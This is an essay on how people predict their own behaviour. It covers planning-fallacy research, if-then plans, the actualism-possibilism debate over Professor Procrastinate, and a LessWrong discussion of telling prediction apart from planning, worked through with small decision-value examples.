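So far, we have assumed how accurately the runner predicts her own behaviour. Psychologists have compared real people's forecasts with what those people went on to do. On average, people expect to finish their work sooner, give more to charity and keep more of their resolutions than they do. These errors are easy to measure, but it is much harder to show that people make them because they think of themselves as free.

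### When students finish a thesis

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their honours theses. Four hadn't finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took an average of 55.5. About 30 per cent of the students finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

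Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" in 1979. People commit it when they are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Students do seem to know that their projects tend to run late, since those in a classroom survey reported finishing about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected.

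The students' forecasts were still informative. Nearly all of them took longer than they had predicted, but those who expected to take longer than the others generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The students may have given early dates to impress the researchers. To test this, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students to predict when they would finish two tasks, one for their courses and one at home, such as mending a bicycle. They told some of them that the study was checking how accurate the predictions were, but this made no difference. On average, the students expected their coursework to take 5.8 days and it took 10.7, and they expected the tasks at home to take 5.0 days and those took 9.2. They were also 74 per cent certain of finishing their coursework by the predicted time, so they seem to have believed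 their forecasts, but only 37 per cent finished by then.

These results show that people are optimistic, but not necessarily that they misjudge their own choices. A thesis can be late because a supervisor is slow to comment or an experiment fails, and a student who overlooks these risks is too optimistic about the world as well as about herself.

### Knowing the record without using it

Ignoring one's past record is a more specific error, and Buehler and colleagues tested for it in two ways. First, they recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71 per cent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go and 3 per cent were about possible problems. Only 7 per cent were about earlier projects, and most of those were about projects that had gone well.

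The researchers then gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group just predicted when they would finish. The researchers asked a second group to first describe when they had finished similar assignments, and to keep this in mind when predicting. A third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

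| | No prompt | Recalled past work | Recalled it and linked it to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The students who only recalled their past work reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline. They then predicted that they would finish several days before it, much like the students who had recalled nothing. This is good evidence that people can remember when they usually finish and still not use that information in their predictions.

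Linking the record to the task removed the bias, though perhaps only because it made the students imagine events going more slowly. Their forecasts were no more accurate, because they were now too late about as often as too early. Removing the bias would help someone adding up forecasts for forty students, since the errors would largely cancel out, but it wouldn't help one student predict when she would finish.

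The later forecasts didn't lead the students to finish significantly later. So Velleman's idea that a person can make any of several forecasts come true doesn't seem to apply to this assignment, at least for changes of a day or two.

If the students had relied only on their records, their predictions would have been less accurate. They usually finished a day or so before the deadline, which for this task would have meant taking about 9 days on average, but they took less than 7. They were right to expect to finish earlier than usual, but the groups that hadn't linked their records to the task expected to finish earlier than they did.

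A belief in their own freedom is also unlikely to be why they set their records aside. When Buehler and colleagues asked students why earlier work had been late, the students gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to the project than those they gave for a friend's late work. A student who blames a late essay on a broken computer is treating her behaviour as caused. Her mistake, if she is making one, is to think that nothing similar will happen this time.

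### Predicting oneself and predicting other people

The wish to think well of oneself is a more likely source of error when people predict their own generosity. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students at Cornell University about a charity's daffodil sale. The students estimated, on average, that 56 per cent of their fellow students would buy at least one flower, while 83 per cent expected to do so themselves. When the sale took place, 43 per cent did. In another study, students predicted that they would give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

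People who think they are kinder than average might overrate themselves or underrate everyone else. These results suggest that the problem is mostly the first, since the students' predictions were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and 13 too high for others. Epley and Dunning also found that people used information about how others had behaved to predict other people, but were reluctant to use it to predict themselves. This is a failure to learn from other people's records, which is not quite the same as ignoring one's own. The finding also doesn't show whether the students ignored the information because they wanted to look good.

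*Others’ predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, a post on a discussion forum, describes a 2012 study in which Erik Helzer and David Dunning asked Cornell students to predict their next exam grade. An anonymous peer, who knew little more than the student's earlier score, predicted the same grade. The students gave more weight to the grade they were aiming for, while the peers gave more weight to past results. The peers were less optimistic and therefore more accurate, although both sets of predictions correlated equally well with the actual grades.

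The same people also thought that past behaviour was more informative when they were predicting someone else, but that someone predicting them would learn more from their aspirations. This is close to a direct test of whether people set aside their own past behaviour, and it shows that they give it too little weight. They might do so because they believe that their future is up to them, or just because they feel their own ambition more vividly than anyone else's.

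Observers don't always do better, though. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 observers to predict when students would finish the computer assignment, using students who had made their own forecasts without a prompt. The observers saw each student's forecast, along with the student's thoughts, past completion times or both. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past when explaining their predictions, while only 2 per cent of the students had mentioned it. Yet the observers expected the work to take 8.5 days on average, and it took 6.8. Their forecasts were therefore 1.7 days too late on average, while the students' had been 1.3 days too early. Ignoring direction, the average error was 2.7 days for observers and 1.8 for students, a difference that could have been due to chance.

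The students also knew something that their records didn't show. Across the three groups with the computer assignment, actual finishing times had a correlation of 0.66 with the students' predictions, but only 0.19 with their usual finishing times. A student who knows that she has two exams this week and none next week can use that to make a better forecast, and nobody could learn her exam schedule from her past assignments.

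There is other evidence that self-knowledge is useful for predicting behaviour. Osberg (1986) noted that several reviewers of personality assessment had concluded that psychologists might predict behaviour better by paying more attention to people's own predictions than by relying on traditional methods. According to an overview in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people's forecasts of whether they would vote correlated 0.51 with what they did, and their peers' forecasts correlated 0.48. Overall, people are about as good as observers at telling which outcomes are more likely, but they tend to overestimate the probability of outcomes they like.

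### Trusting an intention

In 2006, Derek Koehler and Connie Poon suggested that many of these errors occur because people start their predictions from how strongly they intend to do something now, and don't adjust enough for what might get in the way.

The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions* describes a telephone survey in which Koehler and his colleagues asked people to name a household task, such as painting the living room, or a leisure activity, such as a weekend away, that they wanted to complete within three months. On average, respondents gave themselves a two-thirds chance of doing it. Three months later, 31 per cent had. Shoppers leaving a hardware store were also overconfident about the projects they had just bought materials for.

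This is mainly a test of openness. Someone who intends to paint the living room has already chosen to do it, but she overestimates how much her choice raises the chance that she will. She can make this mistake even while remembering all the rooms she didn't paint, by thinking that this time she really means it.

However, people's intentions are good evidence of what they will do. A review of ten meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did. But a person's intention may hardly vary from one occasion to the next. A runner who resolves every evening to run the next morning can't tell from her resolution on which mornings she will get up.

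Poon, Koehler and Buehler found in 2014 that drawing people's attention to obstacles wasn't enough to make their predictions more accurate, because people accepted that circumstances could stop them but still relied too heavily on their intentions. A statistical model that gave more weight to the obstacles people expected didn't improve on these forecasts either. So forgetting about obstacles can't fully explain the errors. A person may know that she could be tired on Saturday and still not know how much to lower her estimate.

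### Do people think they are freer than others?

Unlike the experiments above, those in *People believe they have more free will than others* (Pronin and Kugler, 2010) measured belief in free will, but they didn't check whether anyone's forecasts were correct. In the first experiment, students rated how predictable certain decisions and events were, such as choosing a career or a spouse. Those who rated their own lives gave lower ratings than those who rated a roommate's. In other experiments, students thought more paths were open to them than to their peers.

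The last experiment described in Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010) had 58 student participants. The students thought their own intentions and desires would influence their future behaviour more than a roommate's would influence the roommate's behaviour. They gave less weight to personality, circumstances and history for themselves than for the roommate.

The result about predictability has been replicated, but with a much smaller effect. Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated the experiment three times with a total of 1,031 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They measured the effect with *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the original experiment *d* was 1.08, and in the three replications combined it was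 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person rating someone else gave a higher score than 86 per cent of those rating themselves in the original experiment, but only about 64 per cent in the replications.

The difference also disappeared when 434 people each rated both themselves and someone else. Both ratings averaged 3.44 out of 7. Cusimano (2020) had suggested that people claim more control over their actions than they grant others because they want to be in control. Chandrashekar and colleagues would expect that desire to make people favour themselves even when they rated both together. They think that people who rate only themselves may not consider how they would answer the same question about someone else. But people might also want to claim more freedom and be embarrassed to do so when the comparison is obvious.

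Even if people think they are less predictable than others, this wouldn't explain the planning fallacy. A student who thought her behaviour was hard to predict should have given a wide range of dates or had little confidence in any of them. Buehler and colleagues' students named a date and were 74 per cent sure of it, so they seem to have thought their behaviour was easy to predict from their plans. This fits better with Pronin and Kugler's last experiment, in which people believed their intentions had unusual power over what they would do. If any belief about freedom causes the errors, it is more likely to be this one than a belief that one's choices have no causes.

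To show that believing in determinism improves people's predictions of their own behaviour, someone would have to change the belief and see whether the predictions improved. Researchers have tried to change people's belief in free will for other purposes, usually by having them read a text that argues against it. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis which found that these methods change the belief, but found no evidence that the change affects anything else. So there is little reason to expect that persuading the runner of determinism would help her predict whether she will get up.

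### Predicting from past cases

A more promising remedy is to make people use their records. Planners of large construction projects do this with reference class forecasting, in which they collect the results of similar projects and base the new forecast on them. This is a formal version of what Kahneman and Lovallo called the outside view.

In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tested whether the method also works for personal projects. In two studies with 322 participants, people reported that they usually finished slightly later than they had predicted. Knowing this didn't make them any less optimistic about their current project. In four further studies with 1,425 participants, Friesdorf took people through the method step by step, and their forecasts became less biased in three of the four.

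Buehler and colleagues had asked people how long before the deadline they usually finished. Friesdorf thought it especially promising to ask instead how much later they had finished than they had originally expected. A student with two exams this week can then make her usual forecast, taking the exams into account, and add her usual delay. This makes sense if people are good at judging which tasks will take longer but too optimistic about all of them.

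It may also help to imagine the task as an onlooker would. In one experiment, people who pictured it in the third person thought of more possible setbacks and were less influenced by their wish to finish quickly.

### If-then plans

People can also make an optimistic forecast come true by changing what they do. In the 1990s the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a way to do this, called an implementation intention. Someone who resolves to run also decides, "If the alarm rings at six, then I will put my feet on the floor and pick up my shoes."

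Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan creates a strong link between a situation and a response, so the situation triggers the action. When the alarm rings, the runner doesn't have to decide again whether to run while she is warm and half asleep. The night before, she used the inside view to decide what to do and the outside view to find a cue she is likely to respond to.

An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies and more than 8,000 participants found that these plans helped people reach their goals, with an average effect of *d* = 0.65. The latest, from 2024, found effects from 0.27 to 0.66 across 642 tests, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than 61 to 75 per cent of people without one. The effects were larger when the plan had an if-then form, when people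 rehearsed it and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal. So the plan seems to work best for someone who already cares about running but keeps failing to start.

Few people would choose help with following through on a plan if they thought their intention was enough, and there is some evidence of this. *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) argues that people make too little use of such help because they underestimate how much difference it would make. Later experiments found the same with reminders. Participants were usually more likely to do a task if they received a reminder, but they took one only when it was free.

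## Should people plan around their own expected failures?

People who accept a reminder are planning around a failure of their own. This is easy to recommend when the reminder has no downside, but it is harder to know what someone should do when the safest plan is to give up on the best thing she could do. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem through the example of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the example famous in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986).

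A journal invites Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and he could accept the invitation and write the review on time. But he puts everything off, and he knows that if he accepts, he will probably never write it, leaving the book without a review. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one.

Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 4. If *p* is the probability that he will write the review once he has accepted, then

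$$V(\text{accept}) = 10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10$$

If *p* is 0.3, accepting is worth −4, so he does better to decline. Accepting is better only if *p* is above 0.7.

He may be able to raise *p*. Suppose he agrees to pay a colleague a sum worth 5 to him if he misses the deadline, and this side bet raises his chance of writing the review to 0.8. The bet costs him 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, so accepting is now worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is better than declining. This is precommitment, which means acting in advance to make a later failure less likely or worse for oneself. But if the bet raised his chance only to 0.7, accepting would be worth 2.5, and he should still decline.

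### What he would do and what he could do

Now suppose Procrastinate can't find a bet or anything else that would help. According to actualism, he should choose by what would in fact happen after each choice, including what he would do later. If he accepted, he wouldn't write the review, so he should decline. According to possibilism, he should take the first step of the best course open to him, which is to accept the invitation and then write the review, so he should accept.

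As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, both sides can agree that Procrastinate is able to write the review. They disagree about whether accepting and writing it is a relevant option when he won't do both. For simplicity, they also usually assume that there is a fact about what he would do, so an actualist compares 4 with −10 and doesn't need a probability.

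The main objection to possibilism is that people who follow it can cause harm that they could easily foresee. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate should agree to write the review however bad the result of not writing it would be, even if a student's career depended on his comments and he would certainly fail to write them. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept and write the review, but that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write it. This gives an actualist most of what she wants, because Procrastinate has to answer the journal today and already knows that he probably won't write the review.

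A friend who knew Procrastinate well would advise him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman, defending possibilism, answered that the best advice isn't always true. If a child ought to turn right but always does the opposite of what adults say, they should tell him to turn left. This may explain what the friend should say, but it doesn't help Procrastinate much, because he has the same information as his friend and wants to know what to do.

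Christopher Woodard pointed out that possibilism also looks odd when nobody else is involved. Suppose a woman would be better off if she bought a plane ticket and flew, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane. Possibilism implies that she should buy the ticket anyway, which is hard to believe. Michael Zimmerman replied that what matters is what she can control, and that she can control whether she boards, but she would still waste her money if she bought the ticket.

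Actualism has the opposite problem, since it seems to excuse vice. A conscientious professor with the same invitation would have to accept it and do the work, while Procrastinate is free to decline because he is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more extreme example. A murderer could avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. An actualist has to say that the murderer ought to kill someone today.

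Jackson and Pargetter had a partial answer. In a passage that the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they accept both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write the review. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing anything wrong by accepting and writing the review. His obligation to decline depends on the fact that he wouldn't write it if he accepted, and if he did write it, that would not be a fact. They could say this because they thought what someone ought to do depends on which options are in question, a point that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also takes from their paper. Procrastinate should decline if the question is only whether to accept, but he should accept and write if it covers the whole course of action.

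This means giving up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. It also leaves Procrastinate with two different answers to the journal, and he can give only one of them.

Possibilism can excuse vice too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Apathetic Andy, who can play video games tonight and still give money to charity tomorrow, but who will give only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving. A possibilist would say Andy may play, because playing tonight and giving tomorrow is as good as anything else he could do. An actualist would say he should read Singer, because otherwise he won't give.

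Securitism, a compromise, bases what people should do on what they can make sure of now. Suppose Procrastinate would accept only because he means to break his promise, but would write the review if he sincerely decided today to do so. The simplest kind of actualist would let him decline, but a securitist would say he should accept and write it, because his failure depends on a plan he can drop today. If he would put the work off no matter what he decided today, securitism implies that he should decline. Douglas Portmore's version also requires that he could make sure of the act without having attitudes he ought not to have, such as a false belief that his life depends on the review.

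This seems to be the right distinction for practical purposes. It resembles the difference between a runner who keeps her evening decisions and one who usually breaks them. The first can simply decide to run, but the second needs to do something else tonight, such as moving her alarm clock across the room. Critics object that securitism still excuses people whose faults are deep enough. But what someone should do today is a separate question from whether others may blame her for needing a second-best plan.

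### Treating the record as evidence of difficulty

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić argues that a person shouldn't use her record to predict things that are up to her. If training for a marathon is up to the runner, she should settle whether she will train by weighing the reasons for and against it. If she instead looks at how often she has failed before, she treats the training as if it were not up to her, which Marušić calls "epistemic evasion".

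Like Vavova, he thinks her record still matters as a sign of how hard the training will be. She should consider this when deciding whether the marathon is worth the effort and how to prepare for it.

Marušić and Schwenkler develop this view with a comparison Vavova also used, between winning a place in a marathon by lottery and going through with the race. They put the chance of each at 80 per cent. The runner can decide to run if she wins a place, but it would make no sense for her to decide to run if she turns out to run.

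Her decision also has unspoken conditions. She doesn't intend to run with a badly injured ankle, but she does intend to run even if she would rather stay in bed. Either could keep her from running, and she can take precautions against both. She might avoid basketball before the race to protect her ankle, and watch *Chariots of Fire* to protect her motivation. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, the difference is that an injured ankle would be a good reason not to run, while merely wanting to stay in bed would not.

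Marušić and Schwenkler think decision theory misses this difference. Suppose the runner can train alone, join a training group, or join the group and hire a personal trainer. She calculates that the group is the best value and gives her an 80% chance of running the marathon. She then seems committed to saying, "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't." Marušić and Schwenkler find this incoherent. On their view, an election forecaster tries to match facts that don't depend on the forecaster's reasoning, but the runner's reasoning is supposed to settle what she will do. So she can believe that she will run without having the evidence a forecaster would need.

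They don't claim that she knows she will run. Someone who does a long calculation correctly doesn't know the answer if she has good evidence that she often makes mistakes. In the same way, a 20 per cent chance of failure can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run. She should still resolve to run, even though a bookmaker would be less confident than she is that she will.

Someone who makes a promise or a resolution, as Vavova's runner does when she resolves to train, can seem forced either to be insincere or to ignore evidence that they may fail. On Marušić's view, Procrastinate can sincerely promise a review if he has good reasons to write it and has faced how difficult it will be. But even if he is sincere, the editor has to decide whether to ask someone else, so she needs the bookmaker's figure for how likely he is to write it. Procrastinate misleads her if he keeps that figure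 to himself.

The runner also seems to need a forecast to choose a training plan. To know whether the trainer is worth the money, she has to estimate how much he would raise her chance of running the marathon, and she can't work that out just from knowing that marathons are difficult.

Hieronymi agrees that evidence of weakness should affect a person's plans but thinks it can also support a prediction. She adds that difficulty is often the wrong description of the problem. Procrastinate's trouble is that he is likely to change his mind. If he could count on himself, accepting the invitation and writing the review might be easier than arranging bets and reminders. Marušić also argues that a person doesn't have to join other people in treating her past as evidence that she will fail. Hieronymi thinks this is right in some cases but points out that a person may find the bookmaker convincing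 anyway, and she then needs to know what to do.

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White defends self-prediction against the charge that it is evasive. He imagines someone deciding whether to call his mother on Mother's Day. It would be nice to call, but their conversations usually go badly, and he expects to say something cruel. White thinks he should arguably send an email instead. The son predicts his cruelty without denying that he would choose his words and be responsible for them. He admits only that he can't settle now whether he will be kind, because he would probably abandon any resolution to be kind once they were talking.

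Marušić also worries that if people let predictions limit what they decide, they will stop giving their reasons the weight they deserve. White answers with the example of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green expects that if he goes in to confess, he will turn around and walk out. He may still have to go in, because confessing matters so much that even a small chance of it is worth the attempt. Someone who reasons this way takes the prediction into account and still considers why the act matters.

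### Pierre and the secret

White doesn't think that people should simply maximize expected value given how they are likely to behave, which is roughly the view Jackson defended in 2014. He gives the example of Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually. He can impress some popular people by telling it now, so he does, reasoning that he might as well get something out of it.

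Pierre's calculation may be correct. If he is going to betray his friend anyway, it is better for him to gain something by it than nothing. Yet he seems to be making an excuse, while the son who sends an email does not. Selfishness doesn't explain the difference, since White thinks it would still be wrong for Pierre to tell the secret to cheer up somebody else. White also describes a man on a strict diet who eats a pizza because he will never keep to the diet for long. He too seems to be making an excuse, although his reasons all concern himself.

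White's explanation compares three courses of action. The best is the one the person would take if he could rely on himself, the worst is the one he expects if he tries and fails, and the second-best is the alternative he is considering:

| | The son | Pierre |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Call and be kind | Keep the secret |
| Second-best | Send an email | Tell now and gain by it |
| Worst | Call and be cruel | Tell later and gain nothing |

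The son prefers an email to a cruel call because an email would spare his mother's feelings. That isn't a reason to prefer an email to a kind call, so it doesn't conflict with the best course. Pierre prefers telling the secret now to telling it later because he wants to be popular. That is also a reason to tell now instead of keeping the secret, but his duty to his friend outweighs it. According to White, Pierre can't go back to relying on that reason just because he expects to fail in his duty. Someone may choose a second-best course only if it is justified without any reasons that are outweighed in this way. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint because it stops people from treating their own faults as an opportunity.

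White then changes the example so that Pierre expects to blurt the secret out later, and do far more damage to his friend's reputation, if he doesn't get it off his chest now. White thinks Pierre may be justified in telling someone now if he does it to limit the damage. Protecting his friend's reputation doesn't conflict with keeping the secret, so he may act for that reason even though he expects to fail at keeping quiet.

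White's rule can also change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose that 2 of the 4 points for declining come from a weekend away that he would have to cancel if he accepted. The weekend is a reason to decline rather than accept and write the review, but the value of the review outweighs it, so under the rule he should leave it out and count declining as worth only 2. If his chance of writing the review is 0.3, accepting is worth −4 and he should still decline. If his chance is 0.65, accepting is worth 3, so he should accept, though he would decline if he counted the weekend.

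Someone who judges acts only by their results will object that the rule can make things worse. If Pierre is certain to tell the secret, his friend loses just as much whether he tells it now or later, and following the rule makes Pierre miss a chance to gain something. White accepts that telling now might have the better outcome but denies that this gives Pierre a good reason to do it. He also admits that the rule would forbid nothing if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness, though he finds that view implausible. In practice the objection matters less, because Pierre is rarely certain to tell, and telling now gives up whatever chance he had of keeping the secret.

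White is less sure about another case. Patty is trying to give up smoking and keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and doesn't want to waste $10. Her thrift doesn't conflict with giving up, so the anti-opportunism rule doesn't apply. But something seems wrong with her plan, because having the cigarettes in the house makes it harder to stop. White wonders whether people should discount the cost of failure when they consider acts that would help them succeed, such as throwing the packet away.

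Patty may not need another rule. If throwing the packet away raised her chance of giving up by one percentage point, it would be worth $10 as long as giving up was worth more than $1,000 to her. Keeping an expensive ashtray seems less objectionable, presumably because it wouldn't tempt her to smoke. White sees the appeal of this explanation but is inclined to think that Patty should put success first anyway, as part of taking herself seriously as a rational agent.

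### When the prediction and the decision conflict

Hieronymi calls cases like these unhappy. In an unhappy case, a person's evidence and her reasons for acting point to incompatible futures. For example, a mother thinks she should let her child cry but knows that she won't, or an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father. In one of Hieronymi's happy cases, a bride predicts that she will do what she also thinks she should do.

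The best response is usually to find a way to do the right thing after all. The mother can leave the child with her partner and go out. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Procrastinate can make a side bet. But Hieronymi thinks something is still wrong even when a precaution works. When all is well, a person plans to write the review and counts on herself to do it. If she needs a bet, she is treating her later decision as though someone else were going to make it. Hieronymi considers this an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

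If no such precaution is available, a person can settle for the next-best outcome, as Procrastinate does when he declines. He gives up the chance to write the review, but he also avoids the bad decision to put it off, because he never faces that choice.

He could instead resolve to write the review regardless of the evidence. Hieronymi thinks this would be irresponsible, because other people would suffer if he failed. Oedipus's case is different because the oracle's prediction doesn't rest on doubt about his resolve, and the Fates have to deceive him to make it come true. He may have no better option than to resist. Hieronymi writes that resistance can be recommended only to the strong.

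People can also go along with the decision they expect to make. Some who do this show what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), and Hieronymi finds two forms of it in his work. In one, someone pretends that a prediction has settled the matter without her having to decide. White gives the example of a man who has come into some money. His friends urge him to save it, and he answers that he will probably gamble it away, as anyone who knows him would expect. He talks as if he had no part in it, but he will gamble the money only if he decides to.

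The other form of bad faith is the reverse. Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop but finds, when he comes near the gaming table, that his resolution doesn't hold him back. On Hieronymi's interpretation, he has tried to treat his decision as settling the future in advance, as if he would never have to keep it up. A runner would make the same mistake if she resolved on Sunday to run every morning and expected that to be enough to get her out of bed on Thursday.

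Pierre doesn't make either mistake. He knows that betraying his friend is his own decision, and he makes it. Hieronymi therefore thinks he acts irresponsibly but not in bad faith. She agrees with White about both versions of the story but explains the difference between them in another way. White objects that Pierre treats his own flaw as a benefit. Hieronymi replies that the second Pierre also uses his weakness as a reason for telling the secret, and there is nothing wrong with that. The first Pierre goes wrong because he acts on the same kind of reason that would make the later betrayal wrong. He already thinks popularity would be a poor reason to tell the secret next month, so he shouldn't tell it today to become popular. In her view, someone looking for a next-best plan should still be guided by the reasons she would act on if she could count on herself.

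A person may face a temptation she predicted without having any plan for it. Even then, she can't leave the decision to her prediction. If she gives in, she may have changed her mind about what she has most reason to do, or she may be acting against what she still believes. Hieronymi thinks the second case is ordinary weakness of will, and is no more puzzling because the person predicted it.

### Telling a precaution from an excuse

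Planning around an expected failure can be prudent or an excuse, depending on what a person does with the prediction. Its accuracy doesn't settle which, since both versions of Pierre may be right about themselves. If she could ensure that she takes the best course just by deciding on it now, she has no failure to plan around. If she couldn't, she should first look for a reasonable way to improve her chances, as Procrastinate does with his bet. She needs a second-best plan only if she can't find one, and she should choose that plan for reasons she would still accept if she trusted herself.

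Such reasons are easy to invent in the moment. Hieronymi suspects that the second Pierre seems more acceptable partly because he appears to have planned ahead, while the first Pierre and the dieter seem to be giving in to temptation with an argument they wouldn't have accepted beforehand. So it helps to ask whether the argument would have seemed convincing the day before, and whether the person uses the same forecast when it is inconvenient. If Procrastinate says he is declining the review because he finishes only 30 per cent of what he takes on, but accepts a well-paid commission that needs just as much work, he probably has another reason for declining.

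The runner can use her own 30 per cent estimate in either way. She can tell her friend not to wait at the corner unless she sends a message by six, which saves the friend from waiting in the cold and still leaves her free to run. Or she can pour a second glass of wine because she will probably stay in bed anyway. She would skip that glass if she expected to run, and drinking it makes her less likely to run.

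## How can one agent use both views in the same decision?

A runner who pours a second glass of wine because she will probably stay in bed has used a forecast in place of a decision. Ruling out all forecasts of her own choices would be too strict, because many decisions are too big to make all at once, and a person who makes one in parts has to assume something about the parts she hasn't reached yet.

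In December 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether an agent can use both views without confusing them. The argument began under Yudkowsky's *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which describes a trick he occasionally uses for getting out of bed. He turns his attention to the part of his mind that holds his next movement, puts in it an image of himself getting up, and lets the image turn into movement a few seconds later. The image feels like a prediction that he is about to get up, but Yudkowsky treats it as a plan because it serves to control his body. He doesn't talk himself into believing that he is more likely to get up than his past suggests. He grants that people who do may succeed in getting up, since their expectation can overwrite the image that controls their body, but he thinks they could change the plan without changing the belief.

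A reader worried that Yudkowsky had come to think people never really act, but only predict their movements and watch them happen. Yudkowsky answered that brains do reuse some predictive machinery to send control signals, but he thinks this is an accident of evolution. He compared it to the body's use of superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product of metabolism, as a chemical signal. He still sees prediction and planning as different kinds of work, and he rejects active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats them as one.

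His account of getting up rests on introspection, and he expects almost nobody to recognise what he describes. His other example, the chess computer Deep Blue, is easier to check. It kept prediction and planning completely separate and played very well. When it looked ahead, it assumed that it would make the best-scoring move at each of its later turns, rather than estimating how likely it was to make each possible move. AIXI's formula similarly takes a maximum at every later step. The assumption was safe because nothing would lead the machine to choose differently when the time came.

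### Writing a blog post in pieces

One respondent, apparently Anna Salamon, partly disagreed. She accepted that planning and prediction are separate for a single agent with only a few hypotheses and a few possible acts. But someone writing a blog post has far more to choose from, because every possible string of characters is an option. Even reducing the post to 20 yes-or-no choices leaves more than a million versions.

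So she thinks about parts she can recombine, such as which joke to open with, whether to include a certain idea, and whether to write for readers like Alice or like Bob. To choose between Alice and Bob, she needs to predict whether the post will contain the idea. When she turns to the idea itself, she has to decide whether to include it, and a prediction doesn't help. The reply describes a mind that keeps switching between predicting and deciding, and suggests that other intelligent beings might have to do the same.

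This is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky said, since nobody can switch between two activities unless they are different. But switching can go wrong. Suppose the post would have these values, where X is the idea:

| | With X | Without X |
|---|---|---|
| For Alice | 10 | 4 |
| For Bob | 3 | 7 |

The writer starts with the reader. She has cut ideas like X from 8 of her last 10 posts, so she gives herself a 0.2 chance of including it. Then

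$$V(\text{Alice}) = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$$

$$V(\text{Bob}) = 0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 7 = 6.2$$

She decides to write for Bob. Next she considers including X, but it would reduce the value of a post for Bob from 7 to 3, so she leaves it out. She ends up with a post worth 7, although she could have written one worth 10 at any time.

Going back over her choices doesn't help, because each is right given the other. With X out, a post for Alice would be worth only 4, and as long as the post is for Bob, putting X back would be a mistake. Her forecast has also come true, so she has no reason to doubt it, and with 9 ideas cut from 11 posts she will be slightly more confident next time.

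Let *p* be the probability the writer assigns to including X. A post for Alice is then worth 4 + 6*p* and a post for Bob is worth 7 − 4*p*, so Alice is the better choice when *p* is above 0.3. If the writer had started at 0.4, she would have written for Alice, included X and been right about that too. She has two forecasts that would each come true, like the runner who could correctly expect to run on 20 or 90 per cent of mornings, and by relying on her record she ends up with the worse one.

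The writer loses 3 points by relying on her record. She treats her choice about X like the weather, as something that will turn out one way or the other, and plans around it. If she had treated both choices as open and compared the four possible posts, she would have found the best one immediately. People who warn against treating choices as free usually have in mind the opposite mistake, which is ignoring one's record.

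She can also find it with the outside view, by estimating separately for each reader how likely she is to include X. Her figure of 0.2 may be accurate for her posts in general, but she used it for both readers, and whether she includes X depends heavily on which one she picks. If she can rely on herself to do what is best once she has picked, the probability is nearly 1 for Alice and nearly 0 for Bob, so a post for Alice is worth about 10 and a post for Bob about 7. Professor Procrastinate makes this kind of estimate when he considers what he would do after accepting the review.

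Sometimes her doubts should count. Suppose X is difficult to explain, and she often gives up on difficult explanations halfway through. If *q* is the chance that she would manage it in a post for Alice, that post is worth 4 + 6*q*, which is more than 7 only if *q* is above 0.5. With a chance of 0.7, she should write for Alice and expect 8.2. She can be fully committed to X at those odds because, as *Believing In* points out, how strongly someone believes in a project is different from how likely it is to work. With a chance of 0.4, the post for Alice is worth 6.4, so she should write for Bob. If she instead compared the four finished posts and aimed for the one worth 10, she would be making the possibilist's mistake.

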